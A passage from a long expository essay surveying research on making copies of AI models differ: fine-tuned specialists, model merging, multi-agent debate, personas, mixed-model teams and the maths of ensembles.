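Pretrained networks were far more stable, but they could still diverge during fine-tuning if the change was early or large enough. Language models were less predictable than image models. More pretraining did not reliably make the language model BERT more stable during fine-tuning, and on two of the language tasks, the version with the most pretraining had the largest barriers. Kwok and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they fine-tuned OLMo, an open language model, on maths problems. Fine-tuned language models therefore may not always share a basin.

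A barrier is also an imperfect sign that two models behave differently. It shows that averaging them would produce a model worse than either, but the settings (1, 6) and (6, 1) in the small example have a large barrier between them and behave identically. The models trained with Laya's seeds had almost no barrier between them and still disagreed on about one decision in eleven.

An operator could use this instability on purpose by adding random noise to the weights of each copy before fine-tuning it. The noise has to be large enough to push the copy out of its basin, but not so large that it destroys what the copy learned in pretraining. Kwok and colleagues averaged the outputs of the original and the changed network. For image networks trained from scratch, the average was more accurate when the two networks' internal features differed more. Fine-tuned vision transformers, a newer type of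 image model, did not show this benefit, and it is still unknown which changes would reliably improve a group.

Another option is to add noise to finished weights, test many variants and keep those that do well on a particular task. This relies on luck and selection instead of training, and it requires a program that can score the results. Laya gives a rough idea of how much luck can help at the scale of ordinary seed differences. On the swapped names, the accuracy of two plain seeds differed by about eight points, whereas training on similar examples raised accuracy by about forty.

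### What a specialist gains, and what happens when it is merged

That forty-point gain belonged to one of five specialists that Khan and colleagues trained, all starting from the same weights as the plain versions. Four learned from the plain examples plus one extra kind: options with altered names, requests to a personnel department with 12 possible labels, texts containing a planted instruction to choose a wrong answer, or texts padded with hundreds of filler words. Khan and colleagues used the fifth to test a change in the training procedure, and it gained no skill.

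The specialists' skills were barely detectable in their weights. A specialist's weights differed from a plain model's by 1.0 to 1.1 times as much as the weights of two plain models trained with different seeds differed from each other. The researchers compared specialists trained with several seeds and estimated that only about 3% of a specialist's change, measured by squared length, came from the extra examples, and the rest from seed noise. Half of the change was in the last few parts of the network, but copying only those parts into a plain model transferred none of the four skills.

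But the complete change did carry over. When the researchers added the difference between the name specialist and its plain counterpart to another plain seed, that seed's accuracy on swapped names rose from 37.1% to 79.8%, although it had never seen an altered name in training. The direction of the change matters much more than its size, so an operator has to test how two fine-tuned copies behave to find out whether they differ.

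Each specialist needs its own file and its own tests, so a company has a strong incentive to merge them back into one model. Khan and colleagues tried several ways of merging the four specialists. The table shows how much of the specialists' gains remained on average, and how general accuracy changed compared with the plain version.

| Method | Share of the gains kept | General accuracy (points) |
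|---|---|---|
| Averaging the four specialists' weights | 52% | +1.7 |
| Adding all four changes at full strength | 42% | −9.0 |
| TIES, which drops small and conflicting changes | 64% | +1.5 |
| Training one model on all the examples (two runs) | 116% and 120% | +0.9 or less |

The margins of error are wide, and replacing one specialist with a version trained on another seed changed the first figure by up to eight points, but the advantage of training one model on everything is too large for this variation to explain. On average, the joint model learned the four skills at least as well as the specialists did. However, Laya is small, and language models wrote and labelled its test questions. Four larger skills might compete for the model's capacity in a way that these did not.

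For a research team, this result weakens the case for specialists that differ only in their skills. If one model can learn all the skills, it is better to use copies of that model than to train each copy in a single skill. The copies would then be alike again, as the contributor to the compute-overhang discussion predicted for replicas that learn separately. Specialists are more likely to be worth keeping separate if they approach the same problem differently, because a joint model that knows every approach may still choose the same one nearly every time.

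### Training copies for different roles

In *Multiagent Finetuning*, Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025) tried to make copies of one model differ by training each copy on its own answers. Three copies solved 500 maths problems, read summaries of one another's solutions and revised their answers. The researchers treated the majority's final answer as correct, without using the answer key.

They then trained three copies as writers and three as critics. Each writer learned from the first answers that one particular copy had given, but only those that matched the majority answer. If one copy happened to solve more problems with equations and another more by working through cases, each would learn to favour its own method, and further rounds of training could make them differ more. The critics, whose job was to revise the first answers, learned from whole discussions that ended in the majority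 answer. Some of these discussions started with a wrong answer and others with a right one, so the critics could learn both to correct mistakes and to keep right answers.

The comparison group also held discussions, but all its members were copies of one fine-tuned model. The table shows accuracy on the easier levels of a set of competition problems after one round of training. The standard errors are about two points.

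| Model | One fine-tuned model | Separate writers, no critics | Separate writers and critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 56.8% | 50.8% | 60.6% |
| Phi-3 | 56.8% | 56.6% | 58.8% |
| Mistral | 19.2% | 19.0% | 22.5% |
| Llama 3 | 52.4% | 50.5% | 57.4% |

The full method did best with every model. The critics seem to have brought the gain, perhaps because they learned to repair solutions. The middle column suggests that separate writers were not the reason, since without critics they did no better than copies of a single fine-tuned model, and clearly worse with GPT-3.5. The comparison is imperfect because removing the critics also removes a stage of checking.

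Training the copies separately looked more useful over several rounds. Phi-3's accuracy rose from 58.8% to 66.0% over five rounds, and Mistral's rose from 22.5% to 28.2%. With one shared model, accuracy peaked after the first round and then fell.

Subramaniam and colleagues measured the variety of answers in four ways: how improbable one critic found the other critics' answers, how far apart the embeddings of correct solutions were, how often copies disagreed with the majority's final answer, and how much the answers' word probabilities differed according to another language model. By these measures, variety held steady or rose with separate training and fell with the shared model. At least the third measure, disagreement with the majority, can't be a matter of wording. But none of the measures shows whether two copies solved a problem by different methods, and a copy can disagree with the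 majority because it made a mistake.

Making copies differ without training them separately did not work as well. Telling each copy its number and role in the prompt gave Llama 3 an accuracy of 50.8%, about the same as an ordinary discussion among untrained copies. Raising the shared model's temperature to 2 also gave worse results than separate training. However, separate training meant training, storing and running six models instead of one.

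### Dividing the training data

The decline of the shared model is an example of model collapse, in which a model that keeps training on its own output gradually loses rare material and repeats its own errors. This matters for forecasts in which AI researchers write most of the text that later AI researchers learn from.

In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025), Hodel and West tested whether dividing the data among several models slows knowledge collapse. They made 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model and split a fixed set of Wikipedia text equally among them. After training, each copy generated new text, which the researchers pooled, shuffled and divided equally among the copies for the next round of training. At each of ten stages, they measured how well the models predicted real Wikipedia text held out from training.

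A single model trained on all the data did best at first, since each model in a group of 16 had only a sixteenth of it. But the single model quickly got worse, while the group of 16 started badly and improved. Averaged over all ten stages, groups of four did best, though with a larger version of the model, groups of 16 did. Replacing a tenth of the generated text with real text, or raising the temperature, changed the best number of models only slightly.

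Hodel and West's explanation is that a model can learn little from its own output, which mostly repeats what its weights already contain. Another model's output may include something that the first model has lost or never had.

Their result doesn't show that the models reasoned differently. "Diversity" in the study is just the number of models, and the text was split at random, so no model became an expert on one subject. Splitting the text also gave each model less flawed material to train on in every round, which may have slowed the decline, although further tests suggested that this didn't fully explain it. The researchers scored the models one by one and did not test whether the group could solve anything together, so the finding is compatible with the brain study, where training on different shares of the data added almost nothing to a group's combined prediction. Keeping several models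 apart may protect knowledge over many generations even if it adds little to what the group can do in any one generation.

### Different skills or different approaches?

Two specialists differ in skill if one can do something the other can't do even when asked. They differ in approach if both can use a method, but one chooses it without being asked and the other rarely uses it. Laya's specialists clearly differed in skill. The separately trained maths copies may have differed in approach, but nobody sorted their solutions by method.

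A useful next experiment would give the specialists problems with several workable solutions, each of which every specialist could carry out on request. If the specialists still chose different methods when given no instructions, their training would have changed their approach. The experiment should also include copies that were not fine-tuned but were each told in one line to use a particular method. In the slow training run example, a copy fine-tuned on hundreds of diagnosed runs would probably ask for a timing profile first, but so would an ordinary copy told to measure before changing anything. The fine-tuned copy is worth its extra cost only if it also interprets the profile better, or if nobody would have thought to write the instruction.

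Training many versions takes too little computing to be the main obstacle. Ying and colleagues trained an adapter, the small addition that LoRA makes to a model, in about five hours on one graphics processor. In a speed test, a training step for 32 adapters at once took only 8% longer than a step for one. A thousand adapters of that size would have 8.9 billion weights in total, less than a third of the 31.7 billion in the model they modify. When the researchers instead retrained all 20 billion weights in the part of the model they used, its predictions were slightly worse than with LoRA. They did not test whether versions retrained this way differ more from one another.

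Finding a thousand different things to teach is harder. A thousand adapters trained on the same data with different seeds would be close to one model with some noise added. To get a thousand specialists, a developer needs a thousand training sets that lead to different habits. The wrong data can make a population less varied, as role-play training did to the simulated personalities. Training another model from scratch should produce larger differences, but it costs far more, and even different companies' models share many mistakes.

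A team of models also needs accurate members, not just different ones. Ying and colleagues drew 2,000 random groups of 20 from a pool of 261 fine-tuned models, which varied in their seeds, settings and underlying networks. The correlation between members' errors explained only 5% of the variation in the groups' scores and the members' average accuracy explained 23%, but together they explained 97%. The models that differed most from the others also tended to be the weakest, so a developer who picks specialists only for being unusual will often end up with a worse team.

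## Do varied copies solve problems that identical copies miss?

A team whose members are accurate but make different errors can do better than any of them alone. When the members each estimate a number and somebody averages the estimates, a short piece of algebra gives the exact value of their differences. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, applied it to groups of neural networks. If y is the true value, fᵢ is one member's guess and f̄ is the average guess, then

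(f̄ − y)² = average of (fᵢ − y)² − average of (fᵢ − f̄)²

The left side is the squared error of the average guess. The right side contains the members' average squared error and the spread of their guesses around the average, which Krogh and Vedelsby call ambiguity. The table shows three groups guessing a quantity whose true value is 10.

| Guesses | Members' average squared error | Spread | Average guess | Squared error of the average |
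|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 13, 14 | 9.67 | 0.67 | 13 | 9 |
| 8, 10, 15 | 9.67 | 8.67 | 11 | 1 |
| 7, 13, 19 | 33 | 24 | 13 | 9 |

If the true answer is 10, the guesses 12, 13, 14 and the guesses 8, 10, 15 have the same average squared error, but the second set has a much more accurate mean (11 rather than 13) because its guesses fall on both sides of the truth. The guesses 7, 13, 19 are the most spread out, but their mean is still 13, and the extra variance raises their average squared error by the same amount. Random sampling tends to produce this useless kind of spread, as it did on the Fermi questions, where copies scattered around a shared wrong estimate.

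Measuring the spread of copies' answers doesn't require knowing the correct answers, but measuring their errors does. This may be one reason why many studies report how varied copies are, but few report how much that variation improves results.

Votes work differently from averages. Differences among copies help a majority vote when the copies are usually right, but can hurt it when they are usually wrong. For example, if three copies answer three yes-or-no questions and each misses a different one, the majority gets all three right, whereas three identical copies would get two. If each copy instead gets only one question right, and each a different one, the majority gets none right, whereas three identical copies would get one. Even in that case, one copy has the right answer to each question, so someone able to check the answers could get all three right.

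### Taking turns at one problem

Researchers can also build on one another's work, which neither averaging nor voting captures. Hong and Page (2004) model teams that work this way in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They find that a team drawn at random from a large pool of capable problem solvers can outperform a team of the pool's best performers. Diversity here means differences in how people represent a problem and try to solve it, not necessarily in age, race or life experience, according to the University of Michigan's announcement of the result, *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks*.

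*The Logic of Diversity* describes solvers taking turns, each starting from where the last one got stuck. In the slow training run, for example, each 1.0-second step includes 0.6 seconds of waiting for data. One kind of copy always fixes the data supply, which shortens the step to 0.4 seconds. Another always lowers the precision, which on its own only shortens it to 0.8 seconds. Two copies of the better kind stop at 0.4 seconds because the data supply is already fixed when the second one starts, while one copy of each kind gets the step down to 0.2 seconds.

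The theorem requires several conditions. All the solvers agree about which of two solutions is better, and none replaces a solution with a worse one. No solver can reach the best solution from every starting point, and one solver is better on average than any other. Whenever the team has not found the best solution, some solver in the pool can improve on the team's current one.

Given these conditions, the proof is short. In a large enough pool, the best solver appears so often that the team of top performers consists entirely of its copies, which all get stuck in the same places. A large enough random team contains every kind of solver, so at least one member can improve on any solution that isn't already the best.

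Abigail Thompson's *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* calls these arguments "fundamentally flawed". The theorem's conclusion does nearly restate its assumptions, because the conditions guarantee the random team a useful member for every situation, while the top team is one solver repeated. This makes the theorem nearly irrelevant to a university deciding whom to hire, since the best applicants are not clones of one another. But the losing team is a fair description of a thousand copies of the best available model. The theorem also assumes that a varied team has a way out of every dead end, which is in doubt when one model plays every member, since ten personas might all get stuck at the same point.

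Hong and Page also ran simulations in which the value of each solution was random, so finding a good one did not indicate where a better one might be. On smoother problems, where similar solutions have similar values, teams of the best performers tend to do better, although having more methods to draw from can give varied teams the advantage again. In *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, Reijula and Kuorikoski replicated and analysed the models. They concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models give no reliable evidence of when, so experiments are needed to find out when it does for language models.

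### Debate against a simple vote

Most experiments with teams of language models use multi-agent debate, in which every copy answers again in each round. A debate therefore produces many answers, so comparing it with one answer from one copy is unfair. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) compared debate with a vote that used the same number of answers. Three copies of a model debated for three rounds, producing nine answers, while nine copies that never communicated each answered once and voted. The table shows average accuracy across 23 open models, most with fewer than 36 billion parameters, on 100 questions of each kind.

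| Questions | One copy | Debate | Vote of nine | Debate with varied personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% | 90.0% |
| School maths | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% | 88.5% |
| Academic subjects | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% | 75.2% |
| Common sense | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% | 73.9% |

Debate beat a single copy on everything except arithmetic, where the models had little room to improve. It did not beat the vote on any kind of question by more than chance could explain, and it used 3.4 times as many tokens because the copies had to read one another's answers. The vote helped more here than it did among the identical copies described earlier. Part of the reason may be that small models sometimes give answers that a marking program can't read, and these can be left out of a vote.

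To test whether variety makes debate effective, Ferreira and colleagues wrote 50 unusual personas, including a Zen master who speaks in riddles, and measured how different the personas in each possible trio were. They embedded each description, calculated the cosine similarity of every pair, and took the determinant of the matrix of similarities. The determinant approaches 0 as the personas become alike. For two personas with similarity s, for example, it is 1 − s², which is 0.19 when s is 0.9 and 0.96 when s is 0.2. The researchers ranked all 19,600 trios for each model and tested 11 of them, from the most alike to the most different.

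Three nearly identical personas lowered accuracy by 4.3 points on school maths, 4.2 on academic subjects and 7.3 on common sense, compared with a debate without personas. More varied personas did no worse than similar ones and sometimes slightly better. On academic subjects, the most varied trio scored 2.9 points higher than the most similar one. Using personas therefore caused the loss in accuracy, and varying them recovered a little of it.

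Ferreira and colleagues conclude that cognitive diversity is not what makes debate work. This conclusion is open to doubt, because choosing more varied personas did not make the copies disagree more often in the first round. That is good evidence that exotic personas don't reliably change what small models answer, but it doesn't show what would happen if the answers did change. Personas also did less damage with more capable models. With Llama 4 Scout, the largest model in the study, the most varied persona teams beat the vote by 91% to 89% on common sense and 87% to 83% on academic subjects, though with 100 questions of each kind these gaps could be due to chance.

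Varying the temperature among copies made little difference. Votes among copies with temperatures spread between 0.5 and 1.0 scored, on average, within half a point of votes among copies that all had the same temperature.

An operator can instead tell each copy which method to use. In *M3MAD-Bench*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested debates set up this way on 13 sets of questions. On text questions, one copy reasoned step by step, another first identified the general principle behind the question, and the third wrote a program. Average accuracy was lower than in an ordinary debate for all five models, by 1.7 to 11.3 points. On questions about images, the researchers assigned other methods, and average accuracy was higher for all five models, by 0.2 to 3.0 points. The two kinds of debate also ran for different numbers of rounds, so the methods may not explain the whole difference.

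The losses on text are unsurprising, because many of those questions tested medical or general knowledge, and writing a program is a poor way to recall a fact. Assigning methods to copies regardless of the question produces variety by making some copies worse, as with the guesses 7, 13 and 19. In the image debates, by contrast, the assigned methods were all reasonable ways to examine a picture.

Copies may also fail to use the disagreements they already have. *Hear Both Sides* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) added a filter between rounds of debate among copies of one model. The filter, itself another copy, passed on only the answers that differed most from one another and from the majority, which preserved differences that sampling had already produced. Each prompt also contained the previous majority answer and a confidence score for every answer passed on. Compared with ordinary debate,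 average accuracy across six sets of questions rose by 2.1 to 9.7 points, with gains for all four models tested. Adding only the confidence scores or only the majority answer helped less or not at all, so the filter itself seems to have mattered. The filtered debates also scored 1.1 to 5.9 points above a majority vote. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, but this is the best evidence here that copies can gain from discussing their disagreements.

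### Different models in one team

Different models make less correlated errors, so teams of them have more to disagree about. Ferreira and colleagues assembled 80 teams of three different models and again compared debating with voting. Debating scored 88.4%, while voting on nine separate answers from the same three models scored 89.4%. The gap was almost the same on a second set of questions. Teams of four different models did equally well with debating and voting.

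The debating team and the voting team were the same mixture of models, so debate's loss to voting is not evidence against variety. Mixed teams in debate overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical copies. Some of that difference may come from teams in which one strong model persuaded two weak ones, which would be an effect of ability rather than variety. Ability had a large effect overall. Teams of three strong models scored 93.7%, teams of three middling ones 87.0% and teams of three weak ones 75.6%.

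In 19 cases, one of Ferreira's mixed teams of weak or middling models beat a single answer from its best member by at least 10 points on one kind of question, and voting did better than debate even in those cases. But nine answers from the best member would often beat a single one too, so this comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of mixing.

Li and colleagues made a more demanding comparison, against a team consisting only of copies of the best model. They did this for three kinds of debate, using models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

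| Questions and type of debate | Worst single-model team | Mixed team | Best single-model team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, ordinary | 63.6% | 72.9% | 72.9% |
| Text, one copy argues against another | 45.9% | 62.4% | 66.2% |
| Text, assigned methods | 54.1% | 66.3% | 67.0% |
| Images, ordinary | 29.3% | 61.9% | 62.6% |
| Images, one copy argues against another | 27.3% | 49.6% | 46.0% |
| Images, assigned methods | 26.3% | 58.3% | 63.2% |

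The mixed team beat the best single-model team only once, but it was usually within a few points of it and always far above the worst. The comparison favors the best single-model team because the researchers identified the best model from its results, while an operator would have to choose one in advance. Mixing models therefore looks like a good way to limit the risk of choosing badly, as it was for product ideas, but it is less useful to someone who already knows which model suits the work.

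An operator could also spend the computing power on letting a single copy think for longer. Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, analyse this choice with a simple model of shared failure. In a fraction ρ of cases, all the copies are right or wrong together, and in the rest they are right or wrong independently. Three fully independent copies that are each right 60% of the time reach 64.8% by majority vote. When ρ is 0.7, they reach only

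0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 64.8% = 61.4%

If tripling one copy's thinking time would raise its accuracy to 63%, a vote among three independent copies would be more accurate, but a vote among three copies with a ρ of 0.7 would be less accurate. Variety that lowered ρ to 0.4 would bring the vote to 62.9%, almost matching the single copy. In the full model, extra copies help less because copies lose information when they summarise their work for one another and a coordinator can read only a limited amount. Liu and colleagues tested their predictions in simulations that share the model's assumptions, so it is still unclear how well the predictions describe real agents.

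### Tasks that identical copies cannot do

Copies fail at some tasks because they behave alike. Riedl (2025) gave groups of ten copies one such task, a guessing game, in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*. Each copy picks a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers must add up to a hidden target. The copies can't see one another's guesses and learn only whether the sum was too high or too low.

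Suppose ten copies must each guess a number so that their guesses add up to 257. If every copy guesses 25, the sum is 250, which is too low. If they all move to 26, it is 260, which is too high. As long as they move together, they will keep swinging between these two totals. To reach 257, the copies must make different guesses, such as seven guessing 26 and three guessing 25.

Randomness helps here, unlike in the question-answering experiments. In trials with GPT-4.1, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 multiplied the odds of success by about 1.5, which would raise a group's chance of success from 50% to 60%. Riedl then ran 200 groups in each of three conditions: plain instructions, a different persona for each copy, and personas plus an instruction to think about what the others might guess. The personas gave the copies more stable habits, with some tending to guess higher than others, but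 the success rate did not differ significantly between the conditions.

Personas did raise success with some other models, in tests with 100 groups per condition. The success rate rose from 60% to 75% for groups of Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 51% to 71% for groups of Qwen3. Two Llama models made smaller gains that could be due to chance. Telling the copies to think about one another did not clearly raise success further, and with Qwen3 the rate fell back to 58%. Qwen3 tended to reason in circles about what the other players might be doing.

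The particular personas in a group had no measurable effect, and neither did how much they differed from one another. The second finding is weak because all the groups were about equally varied. Riedl drew each group's ten personas from the same list of twenty, and the groups' diversity averaged 5.5 on a scale from 0 to 10, with a standard deviation of only 0.4.

Still, the content of the personas might not matter in this game, because the copies only need some way to stop acting alike, and a cowboy and a quantum engineer will do as well as any other pair. Carlini's agents had a similar problem when they all fixed the same bug in their compiler, and numbering the agents and the kernel's files would have been enough to keep them from duplicating work. How the copies differ does matter when the task is to find a method that nobody has thought of.

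### Picking the right answer

A varied group may produce the right answer and then fail to choose it. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) measured how often this happens in teams of ten identical copies of a small model that debated for three rounds. On school maths problems with unusually large numbers, at least one copy of Ministral-3-8B had the right answer in the final round 53.0% of the time, but the team's vote picked it only 20.7% of the time. Bertalanič and Fortuna call the difference, here 32.3 percentage points, the oracle gap, because an oracle that always recognised the right answer would close it.

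On difficult multiple-choice questions, the gap was between 13.7 and 24.3 points for the three models tested. These figures are harder to interpret because ten copies guessing at random among four options would include the right answer 94% of the time, and no judge could identify the lucky guess by its reasoning. Copies are very unlikely to guess a maths answer that is a large number, so the gap on the maths problems is better evidence that teams discard correct solutions reached by reasoning.

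Debate caused much of the loss with Ministral. A copy that had the right answer to a maths problem abandoned it 70% of the time after reading the other copies' answers. When each copy revised its answer without seeing the others', the team scored 48.3%. For all three models and both kinds of question, private revision scored at least slightly higher than debate, and debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. Copies of Qwen2.5-7B did better on the maths problems after reading solutions to unrelated problems than after reading one another's solutions to the problem at hand.

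Better selection would not help every team, however. Li and colleagues read 100 debates that ended in a wrong answer. In 65 of them, the copies had reinforced one another's false assumptions. A right answer came up during the debate but was not chosen at the end in only 17. This suggests that small models more often fail to produce a right answer than fail to choose one, at least in debates, though sorting failures into these categories takes some judgement.

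A group needs both a good idea and a way to recognise it, and variety can make recognition harder. Suppose ten identical copies always make the same proposal, which is good 20% of the time. The operator then has no choice to make and gets a good proposal at that same rate. Now suppose ten varied copies make ten different proposals, and 60% of the time exactly one of them is good, while the rest of the time none is. An operator who picks at random gets a good one only 6% of the time. The varied group is better only if the operator can find the good proposal more than a third of the time when there is one.

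If a program can test all ten, the operator gets the full 60%, so variety helps most where answers are easy to check, as in the pass@k problems described earlier. The nine copies that benefited from different starting directions also had a server that scored every attempt. In the slow training run, an engineer can try a fix for a minute and see whether the steps get shorter, so it is enough for one copy in ten to suggest a fix that works, even though a majority vote would discard it.

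Random error in tests can also make useless proposals look good. Suppose 100 copies each propose a different training method, none of the methods has any effect, and each test result has a random error with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The best-looking method will appear to improve the model by about 2.5 points. This apparent improvement grows with the number of useless methods tested, so a team has to retest its apparent winners before building on them.

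### Exam questions and research

Nearly all these team experiments used questions with one known answer. A model's usual method is often right for such questions, and a copy that tries something else is more likely to lower the score than raise it. The results also come mostly from small models. Ferreira and colleagues acknowledge both limits and add that diversity may have a different effect on tasks where novelty or synthesis matters.

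Variety should help more in research than in an exam, because several answers can be useful at once and their benefits can add up, as those of the faster data supply and the lower precision did. A team can also try an approach that will probably fail, as long as a failed attempt takes few resources. But there are few direct measurements of whether variety helps. The two Anthropic experiments that gave copies different starting points had conflicting results. Studies of product ideas and metaphors have measured variety far more often than they have tested the quality of the additional ideas.

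Scoring teams by the average quality of their proposals, as is usual, may also hide the benefit of variation. Suppose ten identical copies all propose the same change, which would cut the cost of training by 5%. Ten varied copies propose ten different changes, nine of which would save 1% and one 30%. The varied proposals save 3.9% on average, so the identical copies score higher. But a company that tests all ten varied proposals and keeps the best one saves 30%. If each test is a full training run and the company can afford only one, picked at random, the identical copies save more on average. With two tests, the varied copies are ahead, with an expected saving of 6.8% compared with 5%.
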